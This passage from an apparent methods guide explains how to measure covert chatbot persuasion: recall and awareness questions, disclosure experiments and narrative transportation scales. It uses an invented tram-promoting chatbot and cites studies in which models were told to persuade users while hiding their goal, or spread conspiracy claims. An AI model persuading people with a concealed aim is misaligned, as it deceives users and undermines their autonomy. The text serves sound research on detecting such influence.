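Even the finding about the gap depends on how one treats the control group. The researchers measured the real gap on a five-point scale and the perceived gap on a nine-point one, so the raw numbers aren't comparable. With the standard chatbot, the real gap closed by 44% of its scale's range and the perceived gap by 42%. On these figures, people judged the change almost exactly right. But people in the control group, who read a fixed statement, also reported that the gap had closed, by 13% of the range, although on average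 their views had moved no closer to the statement. Subtracting this leaves a perceived change of 29%, against a real one of 44%. The subtraction is reasonable, but it assumes that people who debated the chatbot imagined as much convergence as those who read the statement.

After users estimate how much their view changed, they try to recall their first answer: "Before the conversation, where did you place yourself on this scale?" If this question came first, a user who recalled a 40 and knew she was now at 55 could work out the change by subtraction. The question is useful because it doesn't ask users to judge the chatbot or admit that it swayed them. Wolfe and Williams used it to show that students who had read a text that argued against their view remembered only a quarter of the change in their view.

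To score the recall question, the evaluator subtracts each person's real first answer from the one they remember and compares the groups. Suppose the tram chatbot's users started at 42 on average and remember 47, while the control group started at 42 and remembers 43. Ordinary forgetting accounts for 1 point of the users' error, and the conversation shifted their memory the other 4 points towards the tram. If the chatbot's measured effect on their opinion was 8 points, users don't remember about half of that change. A slider without numbers makes the test fairer, because some people would otherwise remember typing "40" without remembering what they thought about trams. A small bonus for accuracy gives participants a reason to try.

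### Persuasion knowledge

The most revealing questions come last and draw on the persuasion knowledge model, which Friestad and Wright proposed in 1994 to explain how people recognise and cope with influence attempts. In this model, people learn over their lives what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how to respond. Recognising a tactic changes what a remark means to the listener. For example, a caveat about bus lanes that seemed honest may seem like a persuasion tactic once the listener suspects that the speaker is promoting trams.

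Persuasion-knowledge scales measure how much people agree with statements based on these beliefs. For the tram chatbot, the statements might include "The assistant wanted me to prefer one option" and "The assistant described one option more warmly than the other". The first is about the chatbot's aim and the second is about its method, so they should have separate scores. A seven-point scale can also record partial suspicion, which a yes/no question cannot.

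A high score on such a scale can come from general distrust. Some users believe that every company's chatbot is selling something, and they will agree that this one was too, even after an even-handed conversation. The control group's scores show how common this is. The evaluator can also add statements about tactics the chatbot never used, such as "The assistant told me what most people think". Users who agree with those as readily as with the true ones are expressing general suspicion and probably haven't recognised any specific tactic.

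### Wrong answers about noticing

Awareness questions can create the suspicion they are meant to measure, as Carroll and colleagues warn. The evaluator can make the question about bias less pointed by placing it among others on clarity, friendliness and speed. She can also skip the early awareness questions for a random half of participants and compare the two halves' answers to the later awareness questions.

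Participants can be suspicious before a study starts. Everyone in the book experiment had agreed to take part in research involving deception, and before shopping they rated the statement "I am concerned that AI systems may influence my decisions more than I realize." The consent process and the rating probably made them more watchful than ordinary customers, who might notice even less.

The opposite error is that people fail to report what they noticed. In the book experiment, only 39.9% of the group with a warning and labels said they had noticed any bias. Tang and Shin (2026) found something similar in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, a study of 179 people doing everyday tasks with a chatbot. Half of the group whose chatbot clearly labelled its sponsored suggestions said they had noticed no advertising language. Some of these people presumably never took in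 the labels. Others may have seen them but answered no because they didn't consider an openly sponsored suggestion "bias", which is how Salvi and colleagues partly explain their own result.

If the evaluator knows how common both errors are, she can correct for them. Let $r$ be the share of the steered group who say they noticed bias, $f$ the share who say so when there was nothing to notice, and $s$ the share of people who really noticed and say so. The share who really noticed is then

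$$a = \frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

In the ordinary persuasion group of the book experiment, $r$ is 22.3%. The group whose chatbot only listed sponsored books first suggests that $f$ is 10.7%, which is probably slightly too high because that group did have some promotion to notice. The experiment did not measure $s$ directly. If 60% of people who noticed said so, the true share is 11.6 / 49.3, or about 24%, which is close to the reported figure because the two errors nearly cancel out. If only 40% said so, the true share is about 40%, nearly twice the reported figure.

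The estimate therefore depends heavily on $s$, which researchers rarely measure. An evaluator could estimate $s$ by adding a small group whose chatbot steers so crudely that almost anyone would notice, for example by announcing that it supports the tram and repeating this in every reply. The share of that group who answer yes is the estimate, although people may report crude steering more readily than subtle steering.

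Awareness tests need large samples, just as opinion measures do. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) describes an analysis that pooled 67 experiments on unconscious learning. No single experiment had found significant awareness of what participants were learning, but together they showed a small and clear amount of it. On average, each awareness test had only about a 20% chance of detecting an effect. A study with 50 users per chatbot could miss awareness in the same way, so finding no significant difference in noticing would be weak evidence that the influence was covert.

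### Picking out the "unaware" users afterwards

Because all awareness measures contain errors, researchers cannot establish that influence was covert just by excluding the users who reported noticing it and checking whether the others' beliefs still changed.

Suppose a chatbot's steering works only on people who notice it, perhaps because they find its open enthusiasm for the tram attractive. Of 100 users, 40 notice, and their beliefs move by 0.5 SD. The other 60 don't notice and their beliefs don't move, so there is no covert influence. But 16 of the 40 who noticed (40%) answer no to the question about bias.

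| | Users | Average shift | Sum of shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed and said so | 24 | 0.5 SD | 12 |
| Noticed but answered no | 16 | 0.5 SD | 8 |
| Did not notice | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The evaluator puts all 76 people who answered no into the "unaware" group. Their average shift is 8 / 76, or about 0.1 SD, and all of it comes from the 16 who noticed and didn't say so. That is not far below the 0.14 SD that Shu and colleagues found for ordinary AI summaries of history. With thousands of users, the estimate would still be about 0.1 SD, and the evaluator would be more certain of the false conclusion that the AI had shifted the beliefs of users who didn't notice.

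Shanks explains the general problem through regression to the mean, the tendency of people with an extreme score on one measure to score closer to average on another. A very low awareness score partly reflects low awareness and partly bad luck, such as a lapse of attention or a misread question. People selected for low scores are therefore more aware, on average, than their scores suggest. In the extreme case, the awareness test sorts people at random, so the "unaware" half shows the same effect as everyone else, which looks like proof of unconscious influence.

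Shanks demonstrated this with 200 simulated participants. A single underlying quantity determined both how aware they were and how strongly they responded, with random error added to each score. In this model there could be no response on average without awareness. Yet the participants whose awareness score was zero or less had an average response of 64, compared with 101 for all 200.

He then applied the argument to an experiment by Sklar and colleagues, who reported that people could do arithmetic unconsciously. The researchers hid sums from view with flashing patterns and measured whether people then read out the correct answer faster. Of the 42 participants, 34 scored above chance at identifying part of the hidden sums. The researchers excluded 25 people as aware, and the remaining 17 still read the correct answers about 15 milliseconds faster. A simulation with no unconscious arithmetic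 produced a difference of 11 milliseconds among the people it selected, within the margin of error of the real result. The selected group therefore can't settle whether people do arithmetic unconsciously, though the 17 may still have been unaware of the sums.

Psychologists still argue about whether selecting unaware participants after the fact can be made valid. *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection* is a reply to a 2021 article in which Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin challenged criticism of the practice. Leganes-Fonteneau, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding pitfalls*, propose counting people as unaware only if there is positive evidence that they lack the knowledge in question, which they measure with a Bayes factor, a ratio of how well two hypotheses predict the data. This would be difficult in a chatbot study because a user who has had one conversation gives only one answer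 about whether it was biased, which is very little evidence of whether she noticed. A laboratory participant can answer dozens of questions about hidden images.

Removing suspicious people from the steered group also undoes the random assignment, because those who remain are no longer the same mix of people as the whole control group. For example, supporters of bus lanes may be quicker to notice that the tram chatbot is slanted against buses, and harder to persuade. Removing them would make the chatbot look more effective on the remaining people than it was. Removing everyone who answered yes from both groups doesn't solve this, since people may answer yes for different reasons after a steered conversation than after a neutral one.

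It is safer to keep everyone in the analysis and work with the totals. When the outcome is a choice, the share of people steered without noticing must be at least the share steered minus the share who noticed. In the book experiment, persuasion raised sponsored choices by 34.4 percentage points compared with listing sponsored books first, so it changed the choice of at least 34 people in 100. Only 22 in 100 reported any bias. Even if the chatbot steered all 22, at least 12 in 100 chose a sponsored book because of the persuasion and reported no bias. The real number is probably higher, because some of the people who noticed must have resisted or would have chosen a sponsored book anyway.

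This calculation doesn't select a subset of people, but it still relies on their answers about whether they noticed. If 60% of those who noticed said so, the minimum after correcting for wrong answers is about 11 in 100. The minimum falls to zero if fewer than about 44% of them said so, and only 40% reported bias in the group that had seen a warning and labels.

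## Testing whether the effect survives disclosure

Awareness questions depend on what users remember and are willing to say. An evaluator can avoid this by telling some users about the influence and checking whether it still works. In this disclosure test, everyone talks to the same tram chatbot, and chance decides who learns beforehand that the company told it to favour the tram. If $\tau_U$ is the average effect on uninformed users and $\tau_D$ the average effect on informed ones, the result of the test is

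$$\Delta = \tau_U - \tau_D$$

Both effects subtract the same control group's average, so it cancels out and $\Delta$ is the difference between the two steered groups' average later answers. Suppose uninformed users finish at 51 out of 100, informed users at 47, and the control group, which discussed transport with the unmodified model, at 46. The undisclosed effect is 5 points, the disclosed effect is 1, and $\Delta$ is 4. The evaluator needs the control group only to express this reduction as a percentage of the undisclosed effect, which here is 80%.

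### Reading the difference

A large $\Delta$ shows that the same chatbot moved people less when they knew its aim, so some of its influence depended on users not knowing the aim or not thinking about it. But the 4 points may not all be covert influence. Some uninformed users may have guessed the aim and thought no more about it, whereas a warning would have made it hard to ignore.

A warning can also make people distrust everything a chatbot tells them, including what is accurate. To measure this general distrust, the evaluator can give the same warning to half of the control group. The warning has to be true for them too, so it might read "Some versions of this assistant favour one transport option."

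| Average afterwards (invented figures) | No warning | Warning | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tram chatbot | 51 | 47 | 4 |
| Unmodified model | 46 | 44 | 2 |

Here the warning lowers answers by 2 points even when there is no slant to resist. The slant raises answers by 5 points without the warning and by 3 with it. The warning therefore lowers slanted answers by 4 points in total, and only 2 of those points come from resistance to the slant.

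A $\Delta$ of zero is harder to interpret. Users may have judged the arguments good, in which case learning the chatbot's aim gave them no reason to change their minds. Or knowing the aim may not protect them, because they can't tell how much the chatbot changed their beliefs or how much to correct for it. They may also have skipped the disclosure or already known the aim.

Other evidence can help choose between these explanations. In *Just the Facts*, researchers told 132 people that the AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory, and compared them with 333 people who had the standard conversation. The disclosure did not substantially weaken the effect. Only removing the AI's facts and arguments did, and participants also credited the facts when explaining the effect themselves. The evidence probably convinced people whether or not they knew the AI's aim. However, the researchers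 chose group sizes to detect a halving of the effect, so they could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter.

Disclosure tests need large samples because $\Delta$ is usually smaller than the effect itself. If disclosure halves an effect of 0.14 SD, the difference to detect is 0.07 SD. That takes about 3,200 people per group by the earlier formula, or about 1,150 if the analysis adjusts for an earlier answer that correlates 0.8 with the later one.

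### Telling users that the source is an AI

Researchers have disclosed quite different things to users, and the results depend heavily on which.

| What users learn | How it might read in the tram case |
|---|---|
| The source is an AI | "You are chatting with an AI." |
| It may be biased | "AI answers can be slanted or incomplete." |
| It intends to persuade | "The company told this assistant to win your support for the tram." |
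| Its exact instructions | The company's instructions, word for word |

Labels that only identify the source as an AI seem to change a message's persuasiveness very little. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. On average, the messages moved support by 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from −1.73 to 1.96.

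This label gave readers new information. About 95% of those who saw it believed it, while only 31% of readers without a label thought an AI had written the message. But knowing the source made no detectable difference to how much the message changed their views. The word "expert" may have helped the AI, though, and Gallegos and colleagues caution that a plainer or more sceptical label might work differently.

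Labels can matter more on images than on written arguments. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images lowered belief by 0.21 and 0.25 SD in the claims the images implied. Images probably differ because a photograph is evidence that something happened, and learning that an AI made it removes that evidence, while an argument for paying student athletes is equally good whoever wrote it.

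### Telling users what the chatbot is trying to do

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared an AI label with a much fuller disclosure. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each chatted with GPT-5.6-terra for two to six turns about one of 60 policies. The researchers gave the model the most effective persuasion instructions from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, including an instruction to hide its goal. They presented every chat as outreach by a campaign promoting the policy.

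One group saw no disclosure. A second group saw a card stating that their conversation partner was an AI, and a banner repeated this throughout the chat. For the third group, the card and banner added that the chatbot had been instructed to change the user's opinion. This group's card also stated which position the chatbot would argue for and that the chatbot would conceal its goal, and it quoted part of the chatbot's instructions.

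| | No disclosure | AI label | AI label, intent and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average move towards the chatbot's position | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | 6.3 points |
| Users who openly disagreed in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| Felt deceived, from 1 to 7 | 1.78 | 1.74 | 2.02 |

After adjusting for earlier answers, the label on its own changed the effect by only 0.06 points. The researchers had decided in advance to treat the label as equivalent to no label only if they could rule out a difference of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The 90% interval ran from −1.97 to 2.08, well within that limit. This is much stronger evidence of equivalence than failing to find a significant difference. The label probably made little difference because 98% of the group without one already knew they had talked to an AI chatbot.

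The fuller disclosure reduced the effect by 6.8 points compared with no disclosure. This estimate is sound because participants were randomly assigned to see the disclosure card. The claim that disclosure halved the effect is less certain. Everyone in the experiment talked to the persuasive chatbot, so nobody knows how much their answers would have changed without it. If answers would have risen by 2 points anyway, the real effects were 10.6 points without disclosure and 4.3 points with it, and disclosure removed about 60% of the effect.

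Even users who saw no disclosure somewhat suspected that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. They scored about 4.6 out of 7 on questions about this, and the fuller disclosure raised the score by only 0.57. The 6.8 points therefore include the effect of reminding people of something they already suspected, and can't all be counted as covert influence.

About 79% of the people who saw the fuller disclosure remembered it afterwards. Removing the other 21% from the analysis would undo the random assignment, just as removing suspicious users does. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr instead kept everyone and divided the difference between the fuller-disclosure and label groups by the difference in how many recalled an intent disclosure:

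$$\frac{6.66}{0.791-0.014} \approx 8.57 \text{ points}$$

The 0.014 is the share of the label group who wrongly remembered such a disclosure. The result estimates the disclosure's effect on people who took it in, assuming it had no effect on anyone who later forgot it. That assumption fails if the disclosure made someone wary throughout the chat but they couldn't say why afterwards.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which part of their disclosure caused its effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, which suggest that a much shorter warning may be enough. Before the chat, some participants read a general warning that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present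 only one side of an issue.

In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and the warning reduced persuasion by 1.81 points on a 100-point scale. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced persuasion by 3.23 points, and a version that also revealed which side the model would argue for reduced it by 3.50. Revealing the model's side did not clearly make the warning more effective, but each estimate has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so the two warnings' effects could differ by a few points.

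Orchinik and Rand combined their results into an average reduction of 48.1%. In points, the average reduction was 2.06, which is 24% of the 8.42 points that people who saw no warning moved on average. The two percentages presumably differ because the averages give different weights to topics on which people moved a lot. The chatbot nearly always argued against people's initial views, so the 8.42 points also include some ordinary drift towards the middle. An evaluator should report the reduction in points as well as the percentage.

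### Why warnings about bias give mixed results

A warning about bias can reduce persuasion without telling users anything about the chatbot's aim. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, with GPT-4.1. The researchers instructed the model to persuade them of the view most academic economists hold. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

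Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. This reduced the fall in agreement by 23%. A version that added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and details of his links to that party reduced it by 28%. Both warnings weakened persuasion significantly more than an even-handed warning that AI systems may still be biased. None of the three included the fact that the model had instructions to persuade. The party warnings gave people a reason to distrust the source, and those who saw the stronger one wrote and argued more. Since the model was correcting mistakes, this distrust made people slower to accept accurate information. A large $\Delta$ therefore doesn't show that the influence was harmful.

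Warnings about a biased writing assistant did not reduce its influence on users' attitudes in a study in *Science Advances* by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study's two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education, some of them with an assistant that suggested phrases in favour of it. The attitudes of those who had the assistant moved towards its position by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and they shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of its words.

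In the second experiment, 1,097 participants who had given their opinions weeks earlier wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before the writing task and told others immediately after it. Neither disclosure reduced the shift in opinions, and Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped" (*AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*).

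It's unlikely that these people recognised the slant and simply found the arguments good. Most of those who saw the biased suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most completely disagreed that it had influenced them. The null result may also be less certain than it sounds. If the 1,097 people were divided evenly among four groups, each had about 274, and comparing only their later answers would reliably detect only differences of about 0.24 SD or more. Taking their earlier answers into account would have made smaller differences detectable.

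The disagreement probably comes partly from what the warnings said. The writers were told that the tool was biased, while Orchinik and Rand's participants were also told that a model may be trying to persuade them. The tasks differed too, because users can argue back against a chatbot's arguments, whereas people using a writing assistant are composing their own essays. Williams-Ceci suggested that people may infer their attitudes from what they have written or adjust their attitudes to match it. A warning about the tool might do little to stop either.

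### When users learn about it

The timing of a disclosure may matter as much as its content. Williams-Ceci wondered whether warnings have to appear alongside the biased suggestions to work. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's banner stayed on screen throughout the chat. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, users saw a notice after the chatbot's third reply warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. Tags then marked each manipulative reply, and users could click for an explanation of the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it. Users' beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those of a group without these disclosures.

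These results fit the idea that reminders during a chat work better, but DISARM also gave users far more information than a general warning does. Orchinik and Rand's warning worked even though it came before the chat. To isolate the effect of timing, an evaluator should randomly assign users to see the same message before, during or after the chat.

A researcher should not give everyone the disclosure halfway through and compare the two halves. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) had to rely on this comparison in a study of 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets. Each person had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their views. In two of them, the chatbot received data about the person's heart rate and pupil size and had instructions to adapt its arguments. The researchers revealed this capability after the second conversation.

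After the disclosure, participants' ratings of the chatbot's persuasiveness fell by about 1.6 points on a seven-point scale, but their attitudes moved about as far as before. Disclosure may have changed how people judged the chatbot without protecting them, but everyone learned about the sensing at the same point, so the effect of disclosure is hard to separate from the effects of different topics and greater fatigue in the later conversations. Wei and colleagues checked whether ratings had been declining steadily and found a sudden drop instead, which makes gradual fatigue a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out something else that changed at the midpoint. With only 24 people, the study is also weak evidence that disclosure made no difference to attitude change.

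A comparison group that never gets the disclosure solves this problem. Reversing the order wouldn't, because people can't forget what they have learned. Suppose the tram chatbot moves users 10 points in a first conversation and 6 in a second. If everyone learns its aim in between, disclosure appears to remove 4 points. But if only a random half learn it, and the effect also drops from 10 to 6 in the other half, disclosure had no effect. DISARM's disclosures also started partway through a conversation, but 250 people used the same chatbot without them, so the order of events doesn't explain its result.

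### Telling users afterwards

After the conversation, the evaluator can test whether users endorse their new opinion once they know how they came to hold it. She records the opinion, reveals the instruction to favour the tram, and repeats the question. This adds little work, because researchers who conceal something from participants normally have to disclose it at the end anyway.

People who keep their new opinion after disclosure may endorse it, as most of the shoppers who kept their choices in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment may have done. They may also be unable to undo the influence. Someone who has come to believe that she always leaned towards the tram has no earlier opinion to go back to. People may also repeat their answer to avoid looking gullible, or lower it because they can tell from the explanation that the researchers disapprove of what the chatbot did.

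The evaluator can separate some of these possibilities by randomly dividing the steered users into three groups before repeating the question.

| What users see before answering again (invented figures) | First answer afterwards | Second answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 51 | 50 |
| The chatbot's instructions | 51 | 48 |
| The instructions and their own answer from before the chat | 51 | 45 |

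Ordinary drift accounts for 1 point and learning the instructions for another 2. Showing people their original answers lowers the average by 3 more, which suggests that some people in the middle group kept their new opinion because they had forgotten the old one. People may also move back towards their original answer simply because they were shown it. A further group that sees its original answers but not the instructions would show how large this effect is.

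Users should rate their beliefs again after the disclosure but before any rebuttal, so that the effects of the two can be separated. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants whom an AI had persuaded to believe a conspiracy theory first read that it might have used false information. Another AI then rebutted the false claims in a second conversation, and participants rated their belief again only after this conversation. This order is a sensible way to undo harm, but it can't show whether the disclosure or the rebuttal caused any fall in belief.

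## Using narrative transportation scales

Awareness questions and disclosure tests reveal little about what went on in a user's mind during the chat. Psychologists have developed process measures to study this, and one of the most widely used is the narrative transportation scale, a short questionnaire about how immersed someone was in a story. The scale is relevant here because many researchers think people absorbed in a story argue with it less.

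Suppose the tram chatbot switches to telling users a story about Marta, a nurse who used to sit in traffic for an hour after her night shift and now rides home on a quiet tram with her son Leo. The story contains no argument for the tram. An evaluator might hope to use high immersion scores to identify users whom the story influenced without their noticing.

### Why immersion might lower resistance

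The psychologist Richard Gerrig compared reading a story to travel, because readers mentally visit another place and come back changed. Building on this idea, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock devised a scale to measure transportation in 2000. In *Narrative Transportation*, Green and Appel (2024) define it as a state in which a person's attention, emotion and mental imagery all focus on the events of a story.

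When a leaflet lists reasons to stop smoking, readers may feel pressure to change and start looking for objections. Someone absorbed in a story has less attention to spare for objections, and may not want to spoil the story by raising them. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) describes a stronger version of the theory, in which absorbed people don't realise that anyone is trying to persuade them and so never argue back. If that were always true, immersion would be good evidence of covert influence.

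However, people can resist stories less than other messages even when the intent to persuade is obvious. Ratcliff and Sun found this in a 2020 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), which Green and Appel cite. In an experiment by Strange and Leung, readers learned in advance that a story about a student dropping out of high school did not describe a typical case. The story still influenced their beliefs about why students drop out.

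Immersed people also still think about things outside the story. Tchernev and colleagues asked people to report their attention continuously during a story, and those who were more transported thought more about themselves and the real world. A user absorbed in Marta's journey might well think about her own commute, and perhaps about why the chatbot is telling her this.

### The scale and how to score it

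Green and Brock's scale covers emotional involvement, attention, suspense, mental imagery and loss of awareness of one's surroundings. After the story, people rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much), and their score is the average of their ratings. In *The Transportation Scale–Short Form (TS–SF)* (2015), Appel, Gnambs and colleagues reduced the scale to six items. They chose the items by analysing 179 people's answers to the full scale, then checked the short version in three more samples of 131, 246 and 301 people.

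Below are the six items with the answers of one invented user, who has just read the story about Marta and Leo.

| Item | Answer |
|---|---|
| I could picture myself in the scene of the events described in the narrative | 6 |
| I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it | 6 |
| I wanted to learn how the narrative ended | 4 |
| The narrative affected me emotionally | 5 |
| While reading the narrative I had a vivid image of Marta | 6 |
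| While reading the narrative I had a vivid image of Leo | 3 |

Her answers add up to 30, so her score is 30 / 6 = 5.0. To judge whether that is high, the evaluator needs other people's scores. In *Creative Artificial Intelligence and Narrative Transportation*, Messingschlager and Appel (2022) gave the short form to 325 German participants who had read a story of 300 to 400 words. Their average score was 4.63 (SD = 1.29), so hers is about 0.3 SD above average.

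The scale's reliability in that study was 0.83, measured by Cronbach's alpha, which is higher the more closely people's answers to the different items go together. The typical random error in one person's score is then

$$1.29 \times \sqrt{1-0.83} \approx 0.53$$

A 95% range around her score runs from about 4.0 to 6.0, so it extends from well below the average reader's score to well above it. The scale is therefore too imprecise to classify a single user as immersed or not. Group averages are much more precise, with a standard error of only 0.07 for 300 people.

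High reliability shows that the items measure something in common, but it may be broader than immersion. Scores on Green and Brock's scale correlate at 0.73 to 0.86 with scores on the narrative engagement scale, which covers understanding the story, attention, emotion and a sense of being there. They correlate at around 0.65 with scores on the Story World Absorption Scale, which has items on losing track of time and forgetting the outside world.

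Even questions about a character can give nearly the same result as a transportation scale. In *Empowering Stories*, Isberner, Richter and colleagues (2018) measured both transportation and identification, which means sharing a character's goals and feelings. The two correlated at 0.88 in the first experiment and 0.76 in the second, about as highly as the scales' reliability allows. An evaluator who gets the same result from two of these questionnaires has therefore learned little more than from one.

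### Whether immersion causes persuasion

Green and Appel cite van Laer and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis of 76 articles, in which people who were more transported into a story showed more emotions, beliefs, attitudes and behaviour in line with it. This is good evidence that immersion and agreement are correlated, but much weaker evidence that immersion causes agreement, because most people in such studies rate their immersion after the story, at about the same time as they give their opinions.

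Suppose the story about Marta changes nobody's mind. Half its readers already liked trams. They score 5.5 for transportation and rate the tram 70 out of 100, as they did before reading it. The other half prefer buses, score 4.0 and still rate the tram 40. Across the whole group, transportation is strongly correlated with support for the tram, although the story had no effect. This is a realistic risk, because people are more easily transported by stories that fit what they already believe. In one study that Green and Appel describe, people who believed in their own good luck were more transported by an advert about winning the lottery.

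Adjusting for each reader's earlier opinion would remove the false correlation in this example. It wouldn't help if readers first came to support the tram and then, because of that, remembered the story as more gripping than it was. It also wouldn't help if some people give high ratings to everything they are asked about afterwards.

Comparing stories with other messages gives a better idea of how much immersion matters. Oschatz and Marker pooled 14 experiments in which some people got a story and others got a persuasive message without one. Immediately afterwards, stories were more persuasive by 0.14 SD. The advantage was 0.17 SD for attitudes and 0.16 for intentions, but only 0.02 for beliefs, indistinguishable from zero.

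They then used the experiments that had measured transportation to estimate how much of this advantage came through it. Stories raised transportation by 0.21 on a standardised scale, and each unit of transportation was associated with a 0.05 rise in persuasion. The effect through transportation was therefore 0.21 × 0.05 ≈ 0.01, compared with 0.13 that did not pass through it. On these figures, transportation explains less than a tenth of the advantage of stories. The estimate is uncertain because it draws on few experiments, and the chance of detecting even a moderate effect at either step was below 50%. By the later follow-ups, the effect through transportation was no longer distinguishable from zero.

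Stronger evidence would come from changing how immersed people are and seeing whether their opinions follow. In their second experiment, Isberner and colleagues showed 56 people a short film about a man born without arms or legs who becomes a circus star. Half first read a glowing review and half a bad one. Those who read the good review were more transported (an average of 6.05, compared with 5.36). Their belief that they controlled their own lives rose by 0.28 points on a six-point scale, compared with 0.06 in the other group. The researchers had also expected a larger rise in this group's general confidence in coping with difficulties, but it rose by about the same small amount in both groups.

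The review clearly changed one of the two outcomes, but it may not have done so through immersion. It also made people identify more with the hero. Praise for a film might also make viewers take its message more seriously, regardless of how absorbed they are. Isberner and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether the change in immersion or the change in beliefs came first, since they measured both after the film.

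Researchers have found it easier to reduce immersion than to increase it. Green and Brock asked some readers to look for words too difficult for a fourth-grader, which lowered transportation in their larger test. Asking readers to play the part of a character, as an actor would, did not raise it. An evaluator could give some readers of the tram story a similar distracting task. If the story then persuaded them less, reduced immersion might be the reason, but they may also have taken in less of what happened to Marta.

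### Stories that AI writes

Readers' transportation into a story depends partly on who they think wrote it. Messingschlager and Appel gave people stories by human authors and told some of them that an AI had written the stories. The AI label lowered transportation in the first experiment, with 325 people. In the second, with 489, it lowered transportation for stories about contemporary life but not for science fiction. Messingschlager and Appel had expected readers to doubt that an AI could write well about human experiences it has never had.

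Chu and Liu (2024), in *Can AI tell good stories?*, compared stories by GPT-4 with stories people had written for research and public campaigns. Across three experiments, GPT-4's stories often matched the human ones in transportation and persuasion, but readers generally argued less with GPT-4's. However, the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024), an article about the same research, describes GPT-4's stories as equally persuasive but less transporting.

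In theory, readers argue less because they are more immersed, so stories that draw fewer objections should also score higher for transportation. GPT-4's stories drew fewer objections but did not score higher. Chu described AI writing as consistent, logical and coherent, so perhaps readers found less in it to object to. An evaluator who had measured only transportation would have missed this difference between the stories. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the study is out of date as a guide to how well AI tells stories, but its evidence that the two measures can diverge still applies.

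Chu and Liu found that labelling a story as AI-written reduced transportation and increased counterarguing, whoever had actually written it. Chatbot users generally know they are talking to an AI, so they may score lower on the scale than people reading a human author, even if the story influences them just as much. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, for example, labelling policy messages as AI-written did not reduce their influence. A chatbot's score should therefore be compared with other chatbots' scores rather than with the published averages for books and films.

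### When users help to write the story

A chatbot can also involve the user in telling the story. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that does this with stories about the user's own life. Users answer questions about their circumstances, and the system uses their answers to write an opening in which a policy problem affects them. They then continue the story. When they pause, the system suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore.

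The first experiment had 1,007 American participants. One group used the system to write for about six minutes about needing a specialist and facing a 14-month wait because of cuts to science funding. The second experiment had 894 participants, and its story was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday services. Each experiment also had two comparison groups. One read an expert-written story related to the topic, and the other used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

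| Effect of co-writing, in SD units | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, compared with the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Felt closeness is how concrete people found the problem and how relevant to their own lives. The researchers also measured transportation with four items from the short form, leaving out the two about named characters because no character appeared in everyone's story. They changed "reading" to "writing" for people who had written their own stories, and "ended" to "progressed" because those stories had no fixed ending.

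They then pooled the two experiments and estimated how much of the effect on attitudes, relative to the expert's story, went through closeness and how much through transportation. Their main model assumes that closeness increases transportation and that both can affect attitudes.

| Route from co-writing to attitudes | Calculation | Size in SD units |
|---|---|---|
| Through closeness alone | 0.37 × 0.42 | 0.15 |
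| Through closeness, then transportation | 0.37 × 0.61 × 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Through transportation alone | 0.01 × 0.21 | 0.00 |

Transportation appears to contribute nothing on its own, but this result depends partly on the assumption that closeness comes before transportation. Co-writing raised transportation by 0.23 SD in total, and in the model, nearly all of that rise comes through closeness. If the two are instead treated as parallel mediators, the indirect effect through transportation is 0.23 × 0.21 ≈ 0.05, about a third of the effect through closeness.

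Ashkinaze and colleagues describe these figures as a breakdown of the associations, not proof of causes, because they measured closeness, transportation and attitudes at the same time. Some of the questions are also similar. For example, the satellite attitude questions asked how important the issue was to the person, which is close in meaning to how relevant it felt to their life. That similarity alone would make the route through closeness look stronger.

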